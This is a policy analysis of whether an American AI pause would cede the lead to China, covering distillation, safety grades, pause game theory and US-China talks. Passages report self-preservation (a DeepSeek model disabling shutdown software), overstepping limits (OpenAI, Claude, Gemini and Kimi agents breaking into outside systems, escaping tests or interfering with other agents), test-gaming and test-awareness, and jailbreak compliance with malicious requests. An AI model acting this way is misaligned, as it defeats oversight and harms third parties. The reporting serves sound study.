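A leader that is overtaken during a pause can still regain the lead. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader halts for 36 months while the follower continues and overtakes it. The leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. Its stock of chips grows 64-fold during the halt, so it makes 18 months' worth of progress in less than four. The leader would regain its position through the kind of sudden jump that Belrose warned about. The result assumes that investors keep buying chips for three years while no one may use them to train better models.

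### Security measures compared with chip controls

A government can lengthen the catch-up time by making the leader's work harder to copy or by slowing the follower's own research. Gan compares three such policies, each starting from a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time:

- Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as tighter chip controls might do, lengthens the catch-up time to 13.3 months.
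- Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months.
- Halving the rate of diffusion, as better security might do, lengthens it to 14.9 months.

These measures differ in size, and Gan does not estimate what any of them would cost or whether a government could achieve it. For small changes, the simple version of the model gives a fairer comparison. Cutting the follower's own research by 10 per cent lengthens the catch-up time by a tenth of the lead, while the same cut in diffusion lengthens it by a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, each cut adds about 0.6 months. If the catch-up time is instead eight months, the research cut still adds 0.6 months but the diffusion cut adds only 0.2. The case for putting security ahead of chip controls therefore also depends on the diffusion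 share.

Cutting diffusion lengthens the catch-up time much more if the leader does it long before halting. In the example with four fifths diffusion, halving the rate while the leader continues at full speed would let the gap grow towards 12 months and the catch-up time towards 24. But the gap would take more than ten months to grow even halfway to 12 months. A government that expects to want a pause later would gain most by improving security now.

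### Distillation

The best-documented form of diffusion is distillation, and most of the public evidence comes from one American company, Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused a fourth, Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that Anthropic told US senators Qwen had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that between the February announcement and September, the company found and disrupted campaigns by seven laboratories based in China.

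The September report also describes how the laboratories get access to Claude. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the laboratories send their requests through middlemen known as transfer stations, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards. Some laboratories buy records of other people's conversations with American models from these middlemen. Others have secretly passed their own customers' questions to Claude and kept the answers for training. The laboratories particularly want the model's written reasoning, and they keep devising new prompts to get around the measures that hide it.

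The accused companies have said little. The three named in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation, and Alibaba had not answered the Global Times when the newspaper published its response, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal technique and distils its own models into smaller ones, but it objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission. Fortune (2026) described the February accusation as part of a long argument over where fraud ends and standard practice begins.

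The catch-up time depends on how much the copying improved the Chinese models, whether or not it was legal, and none of these counts measures that. The tens of millions of exchanges suggest that the laboratories found Claude's answers valuable. In its May paper, Anthropic cited a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data. Just Security reports the Brookings Institution's more cautious view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to American performance with far less compute. A laboratory that lost this shortcut could spend the time and money on its own data instead, so Chinese progress might slow by less than the scale of the copying suggests.

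Since existing models would probably stay on sale during a halt, restricting access to them might do more against distillation than the halt itself. As of September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Its generally available models have proved much harder to protect. According to Lawfare, the reselling of access is unlikely to stop while it makes so much money. Lawfare considers penalties against particular companies more promising, but notes that they get caught up in the wider trade relationship with China. In June, Washington was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but did not do so.

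### Papers, hiring and theft

American methods also reach China without anyone querying American models. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project explains that a competitor can learn a great deal by reading the papers and technical descriptions that companies publish, or by hiring away their researchers. The forecasters think this is why all the large companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. Governments could clamp down, but if they moved researchers to a guarded base and took away their phones, many would quit. Those resignations would matter less during a halt, because the clampdown could no longer slow American progress, but the laboratories would still need those researchers when they restarted.

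Some plans for pacing AI development would let more research reach rivals. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to devote perhaps a quarter of their compute to safety research and to publish the results and nearly all the code. Publication would discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety work, because their competitors would see it too. But Chinese laboratories could also read it, and the project assumes that this safety research would advance capabilities as much as devoting an extra 5 per cent of a company's compute to capability research. It acknowledges that publishing all AI research makes less sense for the United States alone than under an international agreement.

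Theft doesn't fit the smooth curve of Gan's model, because stolen weights would close the gap at once. If the chance of such a theft were 5 per cent each month (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft during a 12-month halt would be 46 per cent, and the average time before China drew level would fall from 12 months to about nine. China would still have to do its own research to get ahead, though it could use the stolen system in that research.

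The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a determined state. Like Parrack, it thinks slowing down to improve security might even widen the American lead. But a halt without better security would only give spies more time to steal the same models.

### What Chinese laboratories can do alone

Chinese laboratories have clearly done original work, as *America First* concedes, and the AI Futures Project writes that each country takes ideas from the other. Gan's model doesn't include ideas flowing from the follower back to the leader. If China overtook the United States, American companies could learn from China's open-weight models, so regaining the lead would be easier than in Gan's model.

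Anthropic grants that Chinese researchers are talented and inventive but argues that their inventions have not made up for the shortage of chips. Finding a better algorithm takes many experiments, and experiments need compute, so the country with more chips should also make more discoveries. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about DeepSeek's R1 model. Early reports put its budget at $6 million, which suggested that clever methods could replace chips. A later analysis put the cost closer to $1.6 billion, much of it for chips that DeepSeek had bought just before American restrictions took effect. We can infer little from this about how much DeepSeek copied, since a laboratory that succeeds by buying chips is still doing its own research.

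The forecasters also doubt that China's larger population will help much. In their model of AI research, a thousand times as much talent makes progress only 25 times as fast, because researchers have to wait for compute. They conclude that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would make very little difference, but their own figures suggest a larger effect. If the same rate of diminishing returns applied throughout, twice the talent would make research about 1.4 times as fast, and four times the talent about 1.9 times. That would roughly offset the advantage that Parrack estimates America has from compute. The forecasters are not sure that China has more talent at all, since American laboratories recruit worldwide.

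A rival's own research is also harder to separate from diffusion than Gan's model implies. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories use American models in their research, for example to write code. If those models stayed on the market during a halt, the laboratories could keep using them, and their research would then go faster than with Chinese tools alone.

*America First* calls for measuring how much each foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American ones. That measure would come close to the diffusion share in Gan's formula, although it would leave out theft, hiring and anything learned from unreleased work. So far there are only rough guesses, such as one that the researcher Gavin Leech posted after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Even a good measurement would only show how much Chinese laboratories take while copying is easy. They might replace much of it if they had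 to.

Watching how the lag changes when access changes would be more informative. If American companies blocked most distillation and the Chinese lag then grew steadily, the diffusion share would have to be large. If the lag hardly changed, Chinese laboratories would have shown that they could manage without distillation. Ahmed's forecast of a growing lag combines the effects of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. To separate them, analysts could compare the lag in skills that laboratories most often copy, such as coding, with the lag in skills that depend more on compute.

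## Whether a Chinese lead would be more dangerous

Losing the lead to China does harm only if a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. Chinese developers might be more likely to lose control of their systems, or to release systems that criminals can misuse. The Chinese government might also do worse things with AI that obeys it. The harm in each case depends on how much a country can do with a lead of a few months.

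### How careful the developers are

The broadest comparison of safety practice is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies. An overall score of 4 is an A and 2 is a C. The existential safety column covers how well a company has prepared to control future systems that match or surpass people.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
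|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The American companies average 1.8 and the Chinese ones 0.7, a gap of about one letter grade. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is twice as large, and xAI ranks below two of the three Chinese companies.

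The Chinese companies do worst on risk assessment, where the graders look for evidence that a company has tested its models for dangerous abilities. They do best on current harms, which covers how models score on safety tests and how companies respond when their products hurt people. Z.ai and Alibaba come just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind in that category. The Chinese companies may therefore be doing some safety work that they don't disclose. The institute says it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered its questionnaire.

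Chinese companies disclose very little about their safety testing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021. The companies had published safety results for only 31 of them, and for just nine by launch. The count gives a minor release the same weight as a flagship and leaves out American companies, so it can't show how large the difference between the two countries is.

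According to the index, the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflect the rules they operate under, and leaving safety to the government amounts to "complete passivity". China has required a security assessment since 2023, but it comes just before public release, which is too late if a model misbehaves inside the laboratory.

American practice has been getting worse too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause alone if their models approached specified danger levels, and some now make pausing conditional on what competitors do. This is what one would expect from Shulman's argument about slack, and it suggests that American grades could fall further if China caught up.

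### What tests of Chinese models have found

Government testers have mostly studied misuse, meaning whether a model helps someone who wants to do harm. According to CAISI figures that Anthropic quotes, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests in 2025 when testers used a common trick to get round its refusals, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. CAISI found that it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when the testers used published tricks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

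These comparisons slightly overstate the difference in care. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with extra filters, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai adds to its service. The test is still fair for misuse, because anyone can download GLM-5.2, run it the same way, and remove its refusals altogether.

The strongest models that criminals can download are some months behind the American frontier, which gives defenders time to prepare. If China took the lead and its companies kept releasing their best models openly, defenders would lose that time. This is one of the clearest ways a Chinese lead could be more dangerous.

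There is less evidence about loss of control. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 tests that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran on a DeepSeek model released in October. The model behaved better than earlier DeepSeek models in several tests, including ones involving blackmail. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software 39 per cent of the time, or 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere.

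Fangcun did not run the same tests on American models, and it warned that the DeepSeek model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones in a few months. As models get better at recognising tests, good results become less reassuring in both countries.

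Chinese safety practices may also improve as Chinese models become more dangerous. A company whose models are too weak to hack into a bank has little reason to test whether they would. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, observes that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. Anthropic acknowledges that more Chinese researchers are worried about safety but says their concern has not yet brought safety practices up to American standards.

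### The break-ins of 2026

The most serious known failures of control in 2026 happened at American companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face and also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

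In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard in such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. Meta reported a similar breach, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

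A Chinese model, Kimi K3, has also escaped a test. Frontier Security, an American research firm, said the model got out of a test environment built by the AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Unlike the American models, it did not try to break into anyone else's systems.

These incidents don't show that Chinese developers are more careful. American models are better at hacking, so they can do more when something goes wrong, and American companies disclose more. But the incidents do weaken Amodei's argument, made in September, that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". By then OpenAI's staff had let a test continue after an alarm, and Anthropic had accidentally connected models to the internet.

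Weak safeguards are also occasionally useful. Fortune (2026) reported that when Hugging Face was under attack, the guardrails on the first model it used for defence hindered its response team, so it switched to an open model from Z.ai.

A Chinese developer at the frontier would probably be more dangerous than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, mostly because it would do less to prevent misuse. On loss of control, the best American grade is a D+ and the Chinese grades are all F, so neither country is close to ready. These grades are consistent with a moderate difference in risk, such as 40 per cent for a Chinese system and 30 per cent for an American one, but are hard to reconcile with a difference as large as 40 per cent and 5 per cent.

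### Repression, influence and military power

Anthropic makes the fullest case about political harm in its May paper. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limits how far they can go. AI could do much of this work instead. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications. Anthropic expects frontier AI to make such systems cheaper and more pervasive, and notes that China exports the technology to other autocrats.

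However, China does not need the lead to use AI for repression at home. It built the system in Xinjiang with much weaker technology than it has today, and a model eight months behind the frontier is good enough to read people's messages. The lead would give China new abilities sooner and more to sell abroad. An American pause would affect repression inside China mainly by changing how fast Chinese AI improves. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on copying American models, a pause might even slow that improvement.

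Anthropic also expects the countries that build the most advanced AI to shape the rules for its use. China is already seeking that influence while in second place. In July, Xi offered to work with African, Southeast Asian and Latin American countries through a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that observers view the organization as a rival to American-led efforts.

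The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls the release of open-weight models a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. It compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning because it was cheap and it worked. Price seems to matter at least as much as quality. According to a Center for a New American Security report that Huxiu published in translation, Chinese models cost up to 17 times less than comparable American ones. A pause could let Chinese models surpass American ones in quality too, and so speed up the shift toward them that has already begun.

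The military argument is more serious. Anthropic writes that the Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. It thinks a government could deploy a new capability within weeks. The Center for a New American Security, however, judged Chinese models good enough to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning but found that energy use and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment.

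Cyberattacks are a better example than drones of what a short lead could do, because they need no factories. Anthropic asks what would have happened if a Chinese laboratory had been the first to build a model like Mythos Preview, which can find unknown software flaws and chain them together into attacks. The Chinese government would then have had such a system before anyone else. Instead, defenders got early access, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A lead of a few months could decide whether attackers or defenders find such flaws first.

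### Whether democracies would control American AI

The political argument assumes that an American lead would remain under democratic control. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives some reason to doubt this. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model without restrictions because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

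The dispute partly supports Anthropic's view of democracies. An American company could publicly refuse its government's demands and win in at least one court, and it is hard to imagine DeepSeek doing the same. But the American government was punishing a company for trying to prevent some of the same abuses that Anthropic fears from China.

A company's own limits may not achieve much either. The Future of Life Institute says journalists pressed Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei admitted that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but said the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

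Chinese writers often treat American talk of safety and democracy as a cover for self-interest. The editors who translated the Center for a New American Security report wrote that the security threats it described ultimately served to lobby for suppressing China. They argued that the United States can use the world's dependence on its software and payment systems as a weapon, citing the restrictions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and that Chinese AI helps to break the American monopoly. Xi likewise warned in July against stretching the idea of national security to put one country's interests above everyone else's.

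A country that must depend on one power or the other has good reason to take this seriously. It is less relevant to how each government would use AI against its own people, where China's record in Xinjiang is much worse. On balance, the case that a Chinese lead would be politically worse is stronger than the case that it would cause more accidents. The political case also depends on American courts and elections continuing to restrain the government, and very powerful AI could make that harder.

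### What a lead can buy

Some people think that the leader in AI could soon dominate everyone else. Vice President Vance has warned that after a pause Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*), though in 2023 he was sympathetic to the call for caution.

The argument is strongest if AI takes over AI research. Suppose the leader's systems make its research ten times as fast, and the follower reaches the same stage six months later. In those six months, the leader makes five years' worth of progress at the old rate. If its research becomes a hundred times as fast, it makes 50 years' worth. A country with weapons five years ahead of its rival's might still lose a war, but one with weapons 50 years ahead probably would not, which is what people mean by a decisive advantage.

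The law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would be so fast. So far, each equal improvement in models has required several times more resources than the last, so ten times the effort may bring much less than ten times the progress. Limits on chips, industrial capacity and electricity would also slow progress. The first point is less certain, because AI researchers might find methods that need fewer resources, and Amodei has since become alarmed by how much AI is already helping to build its successors. The second point is stronger, because even if an AI could design a better drone in an afternoon, a factory would still need time to make it.

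They also argue that new capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. It didn't explain how o1 worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek produced its own version four months later. Leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those technologies depend much more on factories and manufacturing experience.

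If AI spreads this easily, the United States could copy the leading Chinese systems just as China now copies American ones, and losing the lead would be less of a disaster. Copying would be harder if the Chinese government kept its best system for its own use, since nobody outside could query it. A country with even a four-month lead could also do a lot of damage with a cyberattack.

Arbel and Tokson think an economic lead would be just as temporary, because users can easily switch to a cheaper or better model. This conflicts with the House committee's comparison to Huawei, whose equipment took years and billions of dollars to remove. Replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing a telephone network. But the committee found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track, and companies can't replace a model they don't know they are using.

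Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has not shown how a better model leads to military domination. To use AI-driven drones, a country also needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and a way to get the drones to the battlefield. This makes a lead in models less decisive in general, but it might make one more valuable to China, which already has the factories and the energy. China would still have far fewer chips to run its models on.

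Anthropic accepts some of this, writing that there is no finish line and that China could make up for an inferior model by adopting AI faster throughout its economy and security services. If so, preserving the American lead in models would not be enough to prevent the harms Anthropic fears, and a pause would risk less than its paper suggests.

Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control, yet when he discusses China he assumes that it will obey the government. The two dangers partly exclude each other, because Beijing can't use a system that has escaped its control to conquer anyone. Anyone who counts both in full when estimating the harm of losing the lead is therefore counting some outcomes twice.

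Nuclear weapons also limit what a country can gain from a lead. Arbel and Tokson point out that many American, Russian and Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so even very advanced AI might not be able to disable them. If they are right, the United States could still deter an attack on itself after losing the lead. Countries without nuclear weapons would be more exposed. A Chinese lead seems more likely to result in a war over Taiwan, fought with large numbers of drones, than in the military domination of every democracy.

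A superintelligence might find a way around nuclear deterrence, but its makers would have to control it first. Arbel and Tokson write that it would be "collective suicide" to build one before anyone knows how to make it safe.

### Whether China is trying to build superintelligence

The worst outcomes therefore mostly depend on China building superintelligence, and it is not clear that Beijing is trying to. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of the government's priorities. Those priorities include the AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy, and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines.

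Some Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government. The Future of Life Institute kept DeepSeek in its index because of the company's sustained investment in research towards superintelligence, although DeepSeek did not have a top-ten model at the time. Anthropic considers the Chinese leadership highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, but a government could want that and still care more about robots and factories than about superintelligence.

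If that is what Beijing wants, a Chinese lead would be less dangerous than people usually assume, because the leading systems would be less likely to escape control or give China a decisive advantage. Beijing's aims could change, though. If Chinese companies avoid the most ambitious research partly because they lack chips, they might take it up once they had more. They might also become more ambitious if a long American pause put them ahead. China's current priorities are a better guide to what it would do during a six-month pause than during a pause of several years.

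### If the lead went to another country

The dangers would be different if another country took the lead. France's Mistral has the lowest score in the safety index, so a French lead might raise the risk of an accident as much as a Chinese one. But the political danger would be much smaller, and France could join a pause by democracies.

Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI. Russia or North Korea would be a much more worrying leader than France, but they and other authoritarian states are more likely to benefit by downloading open-weight models, buying Chinese surveillance systems or stealing American models than by taking the lead. They can do all of that without an American pause, and a pause that slowed frontier development would leave them with less powerful models to download or steal.

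## Whether a rival would also hold back

On 8 September 2026 Bessent objected to a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes the remark and points out that this reason would disappear if China were willing to pause. Whether China would be willing depends partly on what its leaders fear and partly on what the United States does first.

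### Two kinds of dilemma

Suppose two countries each choose whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. Gan gives each country these illustrative payoffs, where higher is better:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country races | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If its rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country races whatever it expects of the other, and both get 1.0 though both would have got 2.5 by pausing. Trust doesn't help, because a country certain that its rival would pause would still race.

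Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous enough to be worth only 2.0. Each country then does best to match what it expects its rival to do, whether that is pausing or racing. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. With these numbers, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44 per cent likely to pause.

The two games differ only in what a country expects to gain by racing while its rival has stopped. People who think the winner would dominate the world expect that gain to be large, so they see a prisoner's dilemma, while those who think the winner would probably lose control of its AI expect it to be small.

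### When a leader should pause alone

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out which of these games two states would be playing. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, but the mathematics is in the open and anyone can try other numbers. Each state chooses once, either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Four quantities determine what it should do:

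- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in compute, research and wealth. It sets the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI is the harm a loss of control would do to both states, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
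- Technological uncertainty is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. The greater it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed guarantees victory.

Roussel and colleagues estimate that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the AI it built. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. The median forecast for human extinction is often around 5 per cent, while in an older survey the combined estimate for a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent.

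In the model, a state that pauses runs no such risk but can still win. This "pause" is therefore closer to very cautious pacing than to a halt in training, and the results are more favourable to Amodei's plan than to Elmore's.

Depending on the four quantities, the two states end up in one of four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, both pause, because each fears catastrophe too much to race whatever the other does.
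- In Preemption, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level and consider defeat almost as bad as catastrophe.
- In Trust, each would pause if it were confident that the other would.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

In subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races, and the leader has good reason to keep pausing. One example is a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty, in which catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good and the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both race. If only the leader pauses, its chance of winning falls to 62 per cent. But the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to less than 6, because only the follower can now cause one, and the follower usually loses. By the paper's formula, the leader's expected payoff is 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 if it races. The follower races because its expected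 payoff is 0.21 if it races against a paused leader and 0.12 if it joins the pause.

Let C be the cost of uncontrolled AI, W the winner's advantage and q the leader's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. At low uncertainty, the leader should pause even against a racing rival if

C > 19.7 × W × q − 1

and the follower should join a leader that has paused if

C > 5.2 × W × (1 − q) − 1

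In a winner-takes-all contest, where W is 1, these rules give the following thresholds:

| Leader's chance of winning | Cost above which the leader pauses alone | Cost above which the follower joins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 95% | 0 | 3.9 |

A leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning should pause alone even if it considers defeat as bad as catastrophe, which is roughly how Bessent sees defeat when he says there is "no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins. A leader with a 50 per cent chance should pause alone only if catastrophe is about nine times as bad as victory is good, but the follower would then pause too. At low uncertainty, Subversion can occur only if the leader's chance of winning is above about 79 per cent. Below that, any danger great enough to make the leader pause alone would also make the follower pause.

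That comforting result requires both governments to see the same danger. If Washington led with 75 per cent odds and put the cost at 4, while Beijing put it at 2, Washington would pause alone and Beijing would race. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing the 2023 pause letter, polls of Americans, the new AI safety institutes and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. China signed the declaration too, but most of these examples come from the United States and its allies and are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders fear.

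Pausing alone also makes more sense if winning is worth less or is harder to predict. Halving the winner's advantage lowers the threshold for a leader with 75 per cent odds from 3.9 to 1.5. Arbel and Tokson's doubt that a lead would last therefore also supports restraint. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold at even odds from 8.9 to 2.2, because extra speed no longer decides the race.

The model assumes that a racing state gains speed in proportion to the risk it takes, which counts against pausing alone in a way that is hard to defend. If the risk is 30 per cent instead of 15, a racing follower becomes much harder to beat, and the threshold for a leader with 90 per cent odds rises from 1.0 to about 3.5. A more dangerous technology would then give the leader a reason not to pause alone. The model also has both states choose only once, so a leader can't pause and then resume if its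 rival keeps racing, as Lifland proposes.

Two countries that both prefer a joint pause may still be tempted to cheat, and Gan uses the payoffs in the first table to estimate how long an agreement could last. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than mutual racing, so each would spend up to that much on monitoring. A 32 per cent chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough to deter cheating, because a country that is caught ends up in the race it wanted to avoid. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and inspectors would have to work faster and at greater cost. In the main example, monitoring costs more than the countries would spend after month 18.9. Halving the cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates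 assume a follower that gets four fifths of its progress from copying. If it gets only two fifths, which is closer to China's share as estimated from the compute figures, the agreement lasts just 2.5 months at the original cost.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at their May 2026 summit in Beijing. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would also let Washington see China's advances and weaknesses.

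In late August, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions. The first was to distinguish real security threats from technological competition. The second was for the United States to show that any rules would bind its own companies, including through outside audits. The Center for American Progress considers the second condition largely met already, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require audits from 2028. The center also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. The proposal falls far short of a pause, but it suggests some willingness to discuss limits on AI.

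An AI that escaped control and caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party has spent decades removing lesser threats. But the Center for American Progress thinks the party probably expects such a system to come from a rushed American laboratory, not a Chinese one. If so, an American pause would remove the danger the party fears most and give it less reason to restrain Chinese companies.

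US and Chinese economic officials met in New York in September to discuss sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's first essay. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Trump said during the visit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to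 set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent announced the most definite result so far, saying both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua mentions only the general call for human control.

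Even if both sides keep that promise, it restricts how armies use AI, not how powerful AI becomes. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The dispute over chips also continued. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to the improved relationship.

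Chinese experts mostly took the American debate as evidence of bad faith. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade told Qi that talk of slowing down was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, said Americans assume that others will "do to them what they would do to others". Bessent says much the same about China. If both are sincere, each country expects the other to race, and in a trust dilemma that expectation is enough to make both race.

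By early December 2026, the talks had produced a dialogue, an alert channel and an understanding about military decisions. Neither country had promised to slow development, and they had not agreed to any inspections. This only weakly supports Bessent's claim that China won't pause, because Washington had ruled out pausing itself and Beijing never had to respond to an offer. The alert channel could still matter later, because if each government hears about the other's accidents, both may come to expect greater harm from uncontrolled AI. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that change moves two states from racing to restraint.

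### What rivals did after earlier restraint

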